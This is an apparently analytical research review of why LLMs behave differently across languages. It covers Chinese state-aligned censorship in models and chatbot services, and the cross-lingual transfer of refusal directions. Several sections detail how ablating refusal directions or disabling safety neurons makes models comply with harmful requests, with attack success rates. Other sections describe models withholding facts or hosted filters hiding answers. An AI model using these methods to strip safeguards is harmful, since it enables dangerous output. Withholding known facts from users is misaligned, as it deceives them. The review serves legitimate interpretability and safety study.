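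They also tried English as a pivot, asking the question in English and telling the model to reply in Simplified or Traditional Chinese. They report that the difference between the scripts shrank in most models but did not disappear, as it would have if only the language of the question mattered. They conclude that the language of the reply probably matters too. How much the pivot helped depends on the measure. By the classifier, the number of models with a significant difference between the scripts fell from four to three, and two of those three also differed on random nouns. By a measure of how opinionated the replies were, the number rose from four to six. Asking in English did cut total refusals from 17,685 to 8,741.

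Ahmed and colleagues also searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, for text from 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. They found text from 325 of them. The models were therefore very likely trained on such text, but the search doesn't show how much of it they were trained on or whether it changed their answers.

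Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in about 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

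They then tested the effect on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight American model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text. They continued its general training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text that excluded both. Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web text answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted state news called it a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news rejected the label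 and cited China's "people's democracy".

This experiment is the strongest evidence that training text alone can produce state-aligned answers, because the versions of the model differed only in the added documents. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models, because Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text and the articles came at the end of its general training. The experiment measured how favourable the answers were, so it does not show that training on state media makes a model refuse to answer.

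Commercial models behave as expected from the experiment. In a blinded comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine annotators judged Chinese-language answers to questions about China's leaders or institutions more favourable than the English ones 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, answers in that language favoured the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries. A comparison of countries cannot rule out other causes, such as people writing more warmly about their own country, but that tendency alone would not explain why the gap between languages almost disappears in countries with a free press.

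OpenAI and Google do not have to follow Beijing's content rules, yet their models give answers closer to Beijing's official position when asked in Chinese, or in simplified characters. Training text could explain some of the difference between languages in Chinese models too. Showing that a developer intended the censorship requires evidence that training text cannot explain, such as a model that omits facts it has learned.

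### What post-training adds

Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refuse less often in English than in Chinese, but that the drop is small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, they argue, the drop should be much larger, because most English text is uncensored. They conclude that training text can contribute to the censorship but cannot fully explain it.

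One objection is that Chinese text can affect answers in other languages. Waight and colleagues found that the effect of the added state media spread beyond Chinese, most strongly to languages with similar writing systems. A Chinese developer's model may therefore give somewhat more official answers in English merely because it was trained on a lot of Chinese text. This objection is weaker against Pan and Xu's data, which concern refusals. ChatGLM, for example, apologised that it could only provide objective information. Newspaper articles contain official views but not apologies of this kind from an assistant, so a model is much more likely to learn them from post-training.

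Pan and Xu's other argument is weaker. They infer that general differences in data, markets or technology cannot be the main cause, because the gap is much smaller on less sensitive topics. This is evidence against explanations such as weaker engineering, which should affect every topic, but not against censored training text, because censors remove text on sensitive topics and leave the rest. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information on it, so a model could learn the facts about these topics from the Chinese internet.

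A more direct test is to compare a chat model with its base model, the version that exists before post-training. Both have learned from the same general text, so if only the base model states a fact, missing training text cannot be the reason the chat model doesn't. A 2026 blog post by an individual researcher reports that the base model of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gives factual accounts of subjects on which the chat model withholds them. The knowledge therefore survived any censorship of the training text, and something in post-training stopped the chat model from using it.

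Frank found that Qwen3.5-9B gives state-aligned answers in both languages, so its base model helps explain why the chat model censors, but not so much why another model censors only in Chinese. A base model also continues a text instead of answering as an assistant. An opening in the style of an encyclopedia makes a factual continuation more likely, while the same model might produce the official account after an opening in the style of a party newspaper.

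Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) likewise describe open-weight Chinese models as trained to censor, and use them to study methods for getting truthful answers from a model. They found that Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. A false answer alone doesn't show that a model was trained to censor, since the model could have learned the claim from state media.

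The most useful comparison for explaining the language gap is between two Zhipu models, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1. According to Frank, they share an architecture, but GLM-Z1's post-training included additional reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both models answered factually in English, but GLM-Z1's Chinese answers received much higher grades for state alignment than GLM-4's. If the models do share their earlier training, the difference in post-training changed the Chinese answers but not the English ones.

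How it did so is unclear. Perhaps most of the political examples in GLM-Z1's post-training were in Chinese, and their effect carried over only partly to English. That would be deliberate censorship that happened to be incomplete in English. Alternatively, training on reasoning may have made the model draw more heavily on official accounts it had already learned in Chinese, without anyone adding political examples, in which case the change would be a side effect. The grades of two models are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

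### Filters in hosted services

Chinese chatbot websites add a further layer of censorship outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied this layer in five services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security symposium. With help from three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each service every question five times, with web search on. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server, so they could often see what the service had done before it displayed an error.

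The services blocked questions at several stages. Some questions were blocked on arrival, before the service searched the web or generated any text. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some after the search began, in Baidu's case sometimes before it returned any results. All five services could also cut off or hide an answer that the model had begun or finished. For example, when the researchers asked Qwen in English who leads China, the network traffic contained a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content, which looks to a user like a refusal.

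The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked in at least one of the five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Every service blocked more questions in Chinese than in English, but the difference between English and Simplified Chinese was only two questions in four of the five services, and larger in Qwen. The sets of blocked questions differed more than the totals. The questions that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked on arrival were exactly the same in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but largely different in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, but the service usually answered both in full in Chinese. A tester who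 used only those questions would conclude that Qwen censors more in English.

Blocks on arrival were almost perfectly consistent across the five attempts, which fits a fixed filter that checks the user's words. Blocks on the answer were erratic. In 349 cases a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, but in only 29 of them did it do so in all five attempts. This fits a filter that reacts to the wording of each new answer, which varies. Such a filter could create a language gap even if it treats both languages alike, because a model that writes more frankly in English will trigger it more often in English.

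Web search can also make answers differ by language, even without a filter. A question in Chinese may retrieve Chinese pages, and a model that summarises them will repeat what they contain. Ablove and colleagues did not test whether this changed the answers.

None of this applies to downloaded models, whose language gaps must come from training text or post-training.

### Detection and routing

Frank divides the model's computation into three stages. The model first detects that a question is sensitive, then routes it to a type of response, such as a factual answer, a refusal or the official account, and then generates the text. On this reading, GLM-Z1 detects that a question about Tiananmen is sensitive in either language, but routes it to a factual answer in English and to a refusal in Chinese. Post-training would mainly have changed the routing.

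Frank's simple classifiers scored perfectly, but they could have done so even with random labels. Stronger evidence that the models detect sensitive subjects comes from classifiers that Frank trained on five of the six subjects and tested on the sixth. For example, a classifier trained on questions about Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Xi Jinping and COVID would have to separate questions about Tiananmen from neutral ones. At the best layer of each of eight models, these classifiers were right 92% to 100% of the time. With shuffled labels, they did no better than chance. The models therefore represent something that sensitive Chinese subjects have in common, beyond the names of particular places and events.

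These tests were small, with two to eight questions in each held-out subject, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Most models still did nearly as well when Frank averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 98%, which is more telling because it means a model can learn the category of politically sensitive Chinese subjects from ordinary text, without a developer who wants it censored.

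Frank recomputed the political direction many times from random resamples of the questions. In Qwen3-8B and both Qwen3.5 models, which censor heavily, the direction hardly changed, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.95. In GLM-4 and Phi-4, which give far fewer state-aligned answers, the similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. Post-training may have sharpened the direction in the models that use it, but with so few models, the difference could also be a peculiarity of the Qwen family.

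Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. It represents political content but refused none of the English questions and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. The example would be more convincing if Frank had reported how state-aligned Yi's answers were, since the Qwen3.5 models refuse nothing either. Frank also left Yi out of the main results because of data problems.

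Frank infers routing from behaviour when an intervention, such as removing the political direction, changes the response while the model still detects the subject. Frank explicitly does not claim to have found a part of the network that does the routing. The claim about language requires a further step, because Frank computed the classifiers and directions from the main set of 48 questions and used the separate Chinese set only to observe behaviour. The results show that models respond differently in Chinese, but not that they detect the subject equally well or in the same way.

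Suppose that neutral questions have a component of 1 along the political direction, sensitive questions in English have 4 and sensitive questions in Chinese have 7, and that the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 5. A classifier with its threshold at 2.5 would detect every sensitive question in both languages, but the model would refuse only those in Chinese. Asking in Chinese would strengthen the same signal rather than trigger a separate refusal mechanism.

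Suppose instead that sensitive questions have a component of 7 in both languages, and the model's threshold is 5 in Chinese and 10 in English. The behaviour is identical, but here the model does combine the subject and the language to choose a response. A third possibility is that the model uses a different direction for Chinese questions, which a classifier trained on English activations would miss. Researchers could distinguish the three cases by comparing the components of matched questions in both languages along directions computed from each language.

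State-aligned answers may not require routing. The version of Llama 2 that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy because its most recent Chinese training text described the country that way. Such a model generates the most likely continuation in the language of the question, and its training has made the official account the most likely one in Chinese. Routing is a more persuasive explanation for refusals, and for models known to have the facts in the language in which they withhold them. GLM-Z1's detailed English answers show that it has the facts, but not that it can recall all of them in Chinese.

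### Chinese tokens inside Qwen3.5-9B

The blog post on Qwen3.5-9B also examined which language the model appears to use internally. The matrix that normally converts the final residual stream into next-token probabilities can be applied to a middle layer instead, and the most probable tokens give a rough idea of what that layer represents. In Qwen3.5-9B, the middle layers produced Chinese tokens even when the prompt was in English.

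The readout identifies only the tokens closest to the model's internal state. If a model represents the idea of a protest the same way in Chinese and English, and was trained on a lot of Chinese text, that shared representation may lie closer to the Chinese word than to the English one. The readout would then show the Chinese word even if the representation contained nothing specific to Chinese politics. Chinese tokens in the readout are therefore not enough to conclude that the model works internally in Chinese and so censors in every language, although that would explain why Qwen3.5-9B is as state-aligned in English as in Chinese.

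Waight and colleagues cite research in which models trained mostly on English use it as an internal pivot when they work in other languages. Yet these models give more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, so passing through English-like states does not make their Chinese answers match their English ones. There is no reason to assume that passing through Chinese-like states has a stronger effect. Testing for such an effect would require at least a comparison with harmless English prompts. If a question about cooking also reads out as Chinese tokens in the middle layers, those tokens reflect how the model processes language in general rather than how it censors.

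The blog post reports that blocking Chinese tokens in the output left the model's English answer unchanged, so the answer does not depend on the model being able to write Chinese. However, this block acts after the last layer and does not change the middle layers, so it cannot show whether the Chinese-looking states there contribute to the censorship. Testing this would require changing those states directly, for example by removing the component that distinguishes Chinese from English text, and seeing whether the English answer becomes more factual.

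The model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before giving its answer, were about 89% Chinese on Tiananmen. The model reads its own trace as it writes, so the trace can influence the answer as a prompt does. A model that reasons in Chinese is in effect giving itself a Chinese prompt, and Chinese prompts make state-aligned answers more likely in many models. The traces are therefore a more plausible cause of such answers than the middle-layer tokens are.

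Even so, the 89% is a correlation. Qwen3.5-9B may have learned to reason in Chinese and to give official answers from the same post-training examples, and its answer might stay the same if it reasoned in English. The figure also needs a baseline, since a model that reasons mainly in Chinese about every event in Chinese history would produce a similar figure. The decisive test would be to have the model answer the same question twice, reasoning once in English and once in Chinese, and grade both answers.

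## Is the refusal direction for harmful requests the same in every language?

In languages where a model reliably refuses harmful requests, the directions computed from different languages are similar enough to be used interchangeably. Removing a direction computed from English prompts ends most refusals in Chinese, and vice versa. The directions are not identical, though, and a model can refuse more often in some languages than in others even when it uses the same direction in all of them.

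### The PolyRefuse experiments

The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who built a dataset called PolyRefuse. They took harmful requests from three English collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and translated both into 13 other languages with Google Translate, including Chinese, German, Thai and Yoruba. Because the content is the same in all 14 languages, differences in subject matter cannot explain differences in results between languages.

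For each language, they first dropped the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, since activations on those prompts would contain little information about refusal. They then computed a refusal direction by the method described earlier and tested it on 572 other harmful prompts. They translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, to label each one as refusing or complying.

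Before any intervention, all three of the models they studied most closely complied more often in Chinese than in English:

| Model | Compliance rate in English | Compliance rate in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 3.1% |

For Llama, this means about 11 compliant answers in English and 68 in Chinese. Llama therefore refused less often in Chinese, whereas political censorship is usually heavier in Chinese. Wang and colleagues still classify Chinese as safety-aligned and give Yoruba, in which Llama complied with 82.9% of the requests, as an example of a misaligned language. The boundary between the two categories is loose, since Thai also counts as safety-aligned even though Qwen complied with 21% of the Thai requests.

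*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and found the same gap in the same three models with a different AI judge. Llama refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 82.0% in Chinese, Qwen 89.5% and 81.3%, and Gemma 97.9% and 92.1%. The paper also checked the Chinese translations, which Wang and colleagues' published quality check leaves out. Translated back into English, the harmful prompts scored about 94 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the gap.

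Other models may not show this pattern. *Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers. The model gave harmful answers to 12.4% of the English prompts and 9.6% of the Chinese ones.

### Removing and adding the direction across languages

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from English prompts only and ablated them while the models answered in all 14 languages. They used models of several sizes from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Yi, the last two from Chinese companies. Compliance rose substantially in every safety-aligned language, even in models that had refused well in most languages, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance also rose in Yoruba, from 57% to 87%.

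This result has two possible explanations. The models may use one refusal direction equally in all languages. Or refusal may be centred on English, the language of much of their training, and other languages may depend on the English direction. In that case, a direction computed from Chinese prompts would capture only part of the English one.

The second experiment reversed the transfer. Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from Chinese, German and Thai prompts and ablated each one in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Compliance was close to or above 90% in all the safety-aligned languages, whichever source language they used. Before ablation, Gemma had complied with fewer than 1% of the English requests, so a direction computed without English text removed nearly all of its English refusals. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Transfer is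 less dependable for languages with little training text, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found uneven results for Bashkir and Tajik.

Damage to the model could also reduce refusals, since a model that produces nonsense does not refuse. Wang and colleagues checked for this in Llama with the English direction. Ablating it cut refusals from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 68.5 to 68.0. As controls, they ablated two other differences of means, taken from other layers or token positions. This left refusals at 100% and 55% and lowered the MMLU score more, to about 66, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

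Even when the compliance rate is high, some answers can give the user less than they asked for. One test prompt was for a social media campaign to ridicule overweight people. After ablation, Gemma complied in German, but its answer included a warning that people might take the campaign badly, and its first idea was a slogan about health risks.

Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, adding directions computed from English, German and Thai prompts at a single layer. Compliance with harmful requests fell to nearly zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance rate fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The test included Chinese prompts but did not add a direction computed from Chinese. Because the test used harmful prompts, it shows that adding the direction can restore refusals across languages, but not how many harmless requests the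 model would then refuse.

### Why a shared direction does not give equal refusal rates

To see why the directions transfer, Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the differences of means from other languages at every layer. The cosine similarity was highest around the layers from which they took the directions, which were layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. They describe the directions as approximately parallel.

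Approximately parallel is enough for ablation. Suppose a Chinese prompt has a component c along the Chinese refusal direction, and that the cosine of the angle between the Chinese and English directions is k. Ablating the English direction leaves a component along the Chinese one of

c × (1 − k²)

If k is 0.9, only 19% of the component remains, but if k is 0.7, 51% remains, which might still be enough to trigger a refusal. These values are illustrative because Wang and colleagues published the similarities as colour maps rather than numbers.

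They explain the higher compliance outside English by how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. Their measure is the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Averaged over all prompts, it was 0.389 for English and 0.196 for Chinese in Qwen2.5-7B. A typical prompt was thus about 64% further from the other group than from its own in English, but only about 24% further in Chinese. The difference between the languages was larger in Llama (0.496 and 0.227) and small in Gemma (0.306 and 0.283).

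A simple example shows how one direction can produce unequal refusal rates. *Minionese* models refusal as a threshold: the model refuses when a prompt's component along the refusal direction is large enough. Suppose the threshold is 4.5 in both languages and five harmful prompts have these components:

English: harmless prompts at 1 → threshold at 4.5 → harmful prompts at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11

Chinese: harmless prompts at 1, one harmful prompt at 4 → threshold at 4.5 → harmful prompts at 5, 6, 7 and 8

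The model refuses all five prompts in English and four of the five in Chinese. Both languages use the same direction and threshold, but the Chinese prompts have smaller components along that direction. Ablation sets every component to 0, so the model refuses none of the prompts in either language. Even if the direction came from English prompts and k were 0.9, the largest Chinese component would fall from 8 to about 1.5, well below the threshold. Adding the unscaled English direction, which has a length of 8 (the harmful average of 9 minus the harmless average of 1), would raise the lowest Chinese component from 4 to 12, and the model would refuse that prompt too.

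Wang and colleagues also moved prompts directly between the refused and answered groups. They computed the difference between the average harmful prompt that a model answered and the average one that it refused. Adding this difference to refused Chinese prompts made the three models comply with 21% to 28% of them. When the difference was subtracted from Chinese prompts that the models had answered, Llama still answered 7% of them, Qwen 21% and Gemma none. The harmful prompts that the models answer thus seem to lie close to those they refuse, as in the example.

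The silhouette score predicts refusals poorly. In Llama, German has a slightly lower score than Chinese (0.218 versus 0.227) but a much lower compliance rate (3.5% versus 11.9%). Yoruba scores higher than both, at 0.317, yet Llama complied with most of the Yoruba requests. One reason may be that the score uses distances in all dimensions, while the refusal threshold depends on only one, so two groups can be far apart in a dimension that has no effect on refusal. When *Minionese* measured separation only in the dimensions that distinguish harmful prompts, the separation stayed high in Chinese, as in other languages with plenty of training text.

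Aziz and colleagues offer an explanation closer to the example. They computed one direction from ten languages with plenty of training text, including English and Chinese, and measured the components of prompts in all 23 languages along it. Harmful and harmless prompts remained distinguishable even in languages where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in those languages had smaller components, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to restore refusals. They report these differences for groups of languages, so it is an inference that a smaller difference of the same kind explains the gap between English and Chinese.

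### Transfer between English and Chinese in a masked diffusion model

The models discussed so far all write one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with a reply of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, and at each step every position can use information from every other position. Refusal could easily work differently in such a model.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on English, Chinese and code. Despite the title, they used directional ablation, applied at every layer, position and step. They computed one direction from English prompts and another from machine-translated Chinese prompts, then tested each in the other language on 100 harmful requests. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to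 judge whether each reply was free of harmful content.

| Source language | Target language | Refusals before and after | Replies judged safe before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 97% → 1% | 99% → 31% |
| Chinese | English | 86% → 3% | 100% → 9% |

The refusal direction transferred both ways between English and Chinese. The English direction, tested on English prompts, left no refusals and 16% of replies judged safe. The Chinese direction left a slightly smaller share of replies judged safe on English prompts. The paper may have swapped the baselines in the two rows, since the English prompts score 97% and 99% elsewhere in it, but the drop is large either way.

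The 31% of Chinese replies that the classifier still judged safe are harder to interpret. The published list of refusal phrases is in English, so the count could have missed refusals in Chinese. Alternatively, the model may have stopped refusing but given vague or harmless answers.

The best English and Chinese directions came from nearby layers and token positions. But when Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's direction to a different model, Llama-3-8B, refusals did not change at all. This is not surprising, because nothing in separate training makes the same direction mean the same thing in two models. The direction that the languages share is therefore specific to each model, and editing a new model requires computing a new direction.

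### Neurons and pathways shared between languages

Three studies from 2026 looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in more than one language. If the same parts produce refusals in English and Chinese, they probably write similar vectors to the residual stream in both, which would explain why the two refusal directions are nearly parallel.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens, for neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They kept those that a language shared with English, which made up less than 0.3% of the neurons.

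Xie and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers instead, which process each token separately. They ranked neurons by how much more strongly they respond to harmful prompts and took the top 5,000 in each of six languages, including English and Chinese. They then kept only the neurons that appeared in all six lists, which in Qwen3-8B was about a fifth of each list. Six random lists of that size would almost certainly have no neuron in common.

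In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied connections between neurons. They identified feed-forward neurons that contribute to refusals, using 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers. They then used two methods to link neurons in neighbouring layers. They looked for pairs that tend to be active together more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, and they set the first neuron to its average value on ordinary prompts to see whether the second one changed. They call the resulting links a safety pathway, and compared the English pathway with those of nine other languages, including Chinese.

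All three teams then disabled the shared parts and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen parts.

| Study and shared parts | Model | Unedited | Random parts disabled | Shared parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, attention neurons | Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
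| | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, feed-forward neurons | Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |
| Miao and colleagues, pathways | Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |

The rates are averages over different sets of languages and prompts, so they can be compared safely only within a row. In every row, disabling the shared parts raised the rate much more than disabling random ones.

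The size of the effect varies a lot, so it is uncertain how much of refusal the languages share. Xie and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for sharing. Disabling each language's full list of 5,000 neurons raised the average rate in Qwen3-8B to 76.8%, so the shared fifth accounted for most of the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, disabling the shared attention neurons raised the rate in Qwen3-8B by about 9 points, while disabling each language's full set raised it by about 26 points, though the second average includes English. Much of that effect seems to come from neurons that the other languages do not share with English.

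Miao and colleagues found that disabling only the shared part of the pathways in Qwen3-8B raised the rate to 91.7%, while disabling the whole pathways, including the shared part, raised it only to 82.7%. This could not happen if the shared links simply added to the effect of the others. Disabling more of the model may make it less able to give a usable harmful answer, or some of the other links may work against refusal.

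The shared parts can also strengthen refusals. Xie and colleagues averaged the activity of the shared neurons they had found while a model refused in English and Chinese, then added this average while it answered in other languages. The average attack success rate fell in all three models. Miao and colleagues trained only the parameters linked to the pathways, leaving one language out of the training data each time. Across five left-out languages, which did not include Chinese, the average attack success rate in Gemma-2-9B fell from 3.7% to 0.7%.

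### Small differences between languages

Refusal directions from different languages are similar, but one from the target language can work slightly better. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) studied a related direction, which separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. Steering away from the assistant character made models give harmful help more often in nine languages. The effect was 2.1 percentage points larger when the direction came from the prompt's language than when it came from English, a small but statistically clear difference. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that their direction from ten languages removed more refusals than the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and about as many in Llama.

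Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found larger differences by dividing activations more finely. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into many features, each with its own direction. In the same three models that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, they selected the five features at each layer that best predicted harmful replies and the five that best predicted harmless ones. In the late layers, the English features were the least similar to those of other languages. In Qwen, the Chinese features were much closer to those for Arabic, Russian, Indonesian and Vietnamese.

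This result can be consistent with the parallel directions because the two studies measured different things. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared a few features that predict whether the reply will be harmful, while Wang and colleagues compared the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Two languages can use different features whose combined effect is in the same direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that languages share the most features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, which is where Wang and colleagues found their refusal directions.

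They also found that changing safety features can change the language of the reply. When they replaced Qwen's features for harmful replies in Vietnamese with the corresponding Chinese ones, the share of output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. The same exchange had almost no effect on the language of Llama's replies. Wang and colleagues would not have detected such a switch in their scoring, because they translated replies into English before classifying them. A model that answered a Chinese request in English would still count as complying.

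### What this predicts for political censorship

The prompts in these experiments are requests for help with things such as malware, fraud and harassment, and none concern Chinese politics. The results apply to political censorship only if a model uses the same direction to refuse political questions.

If political refusals use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests, a direction computed from harmful requests in English should end political refusals in Chinese, without using any political or Chinese prompts to compute it. This would be especially useful for a model like GLM-Z1, which refused political questions in Chinese but not in English. It gives no English political refusals from which to compute a direction, but it may well refuse requests for malware in English. If the threshold for refusal is the same in both languages, political questions would also have to have larger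 components along the refusal direction in Chinese than in English, the reverse of the pattern for harmful requests.

A model could detect a political subject along one direction and then refuse along the same direction it uses to refuse malware requests. Frank's finding that the political and refusal directions are almost at right angles in Qwen3-8B seems to count against this, but doesn't rule it out. The political direction separates sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, so it may reflect how the model detects a subject rather than how it refuses. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, the direction for detecting harm was at right angles to the refusal direction at every layer. Recognising harm still leads to refusal, because later layers can read one direction and write to another.

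Even then, the prediction covers only refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused one of Frank's 16 political questions in Chinese, so ablation that removed only its political refusals would change at most one of the 16 answers.

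## When does a direction computed in one language fail in another?

A refusal direction is most likely to fail in another language when it is computed in a language in which the model seldom refuses. Transfer works better from a language in which the model often refuses. For example, a direction computed in English can remove most of the few refusals that remain in a language where the model usually complies. Other studies from 2026 suggest further limits, but they are weaker evidence against a shared direction.

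### Four source languages in one model

Wang and colleagues found that directions transfer between safety-aligned languages, but the models usually complied with harmful requests in only one of the study's 14 languages, Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova added three languages with relatively little digital text: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). Ivanova machine-translated the prompts and checked the translations by hand, relying on Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than on the three languages themselves. This check is least reliable for Bashkir.

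Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova computed a refusal direction from each language, ablated it, and tested each ablation in all four languages. The table gives the compliance rate after ablation, with a normalised effect in brackets.

| Source language | English (4.9% before) | Belarusian (24.7% before) | Bashkir (87.9% before) | Tajik (92.0% before) |
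|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The normalised effect is

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where both rates are compliance rates. Since 1 − before is the original refusal rate, Δ is the share of the original refusals that ablation removed. A value of 1 means that no refusals remain, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refuses more than before. For the Bashkir direction tested on Bashkir prompts,

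Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.3

In Bashkir, ablation lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 72%, so refusals rose from 69 to 159 on the 572 test prompts. The raw rate of 72% looked like success because, if the model had started at its English baseline, that rate would mean it had lost most of its refusals. Ivanova does not explain the increase in refusals.

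Δ is less reliable in languages with few refusals because it depends on very few prompts. The model refused only 46 prompts in Tajik, so the Belarusian direction's effect of 0.56 there comes from 26 prompts. The same direction's effect of 0.13 in Bashkir comes from nine prompts and could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate after ablation (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the rate before ablation.

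Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusals in any of the four languages is too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, and both changes are far outside the margin of error. The Belarusian change is a Δ of 0.63, larger than the Belarusian direction's effect on Tajik. The Tajik direction is much worse than the English one, but it clearly contains something that refusal depends on.

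Adding the English direction, instead of ablating it, reduced compliance from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but it seldom refuses harmful requests in those languages unless the direction is added.

### Why a language with few refusals gives a poor direction

Ivanova suggests that such a language yields a direction that is too weak or too noisy. The arithmetic of a difference of means shows how this could happen. Suppose that a language's average harmful and harmless prompts differ by s along the direction that really controls refusal, and by n at right angles to it, because of subject matter, wording or chance. Ablating the computed direction then leaves this share of a prompt's component along the real one:

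n² / (s² + n²)

If n is 2 and s is 8, as it might be in a language with many refusals, 6% remains. If s is 1 instead, 80% remains, and the model will probably keep refusing.

The usual method for finding a direction could make this worse. Refusal tokens are hard to identify when few replies are refusals. The method also drops harmful prompts that the model is not inclined to refuse, which would discard most of them in Bashkir. When the refusal score is already low, removing any candidate direction can lower it only a little, so the choice between candidates may be close to arbitrary.

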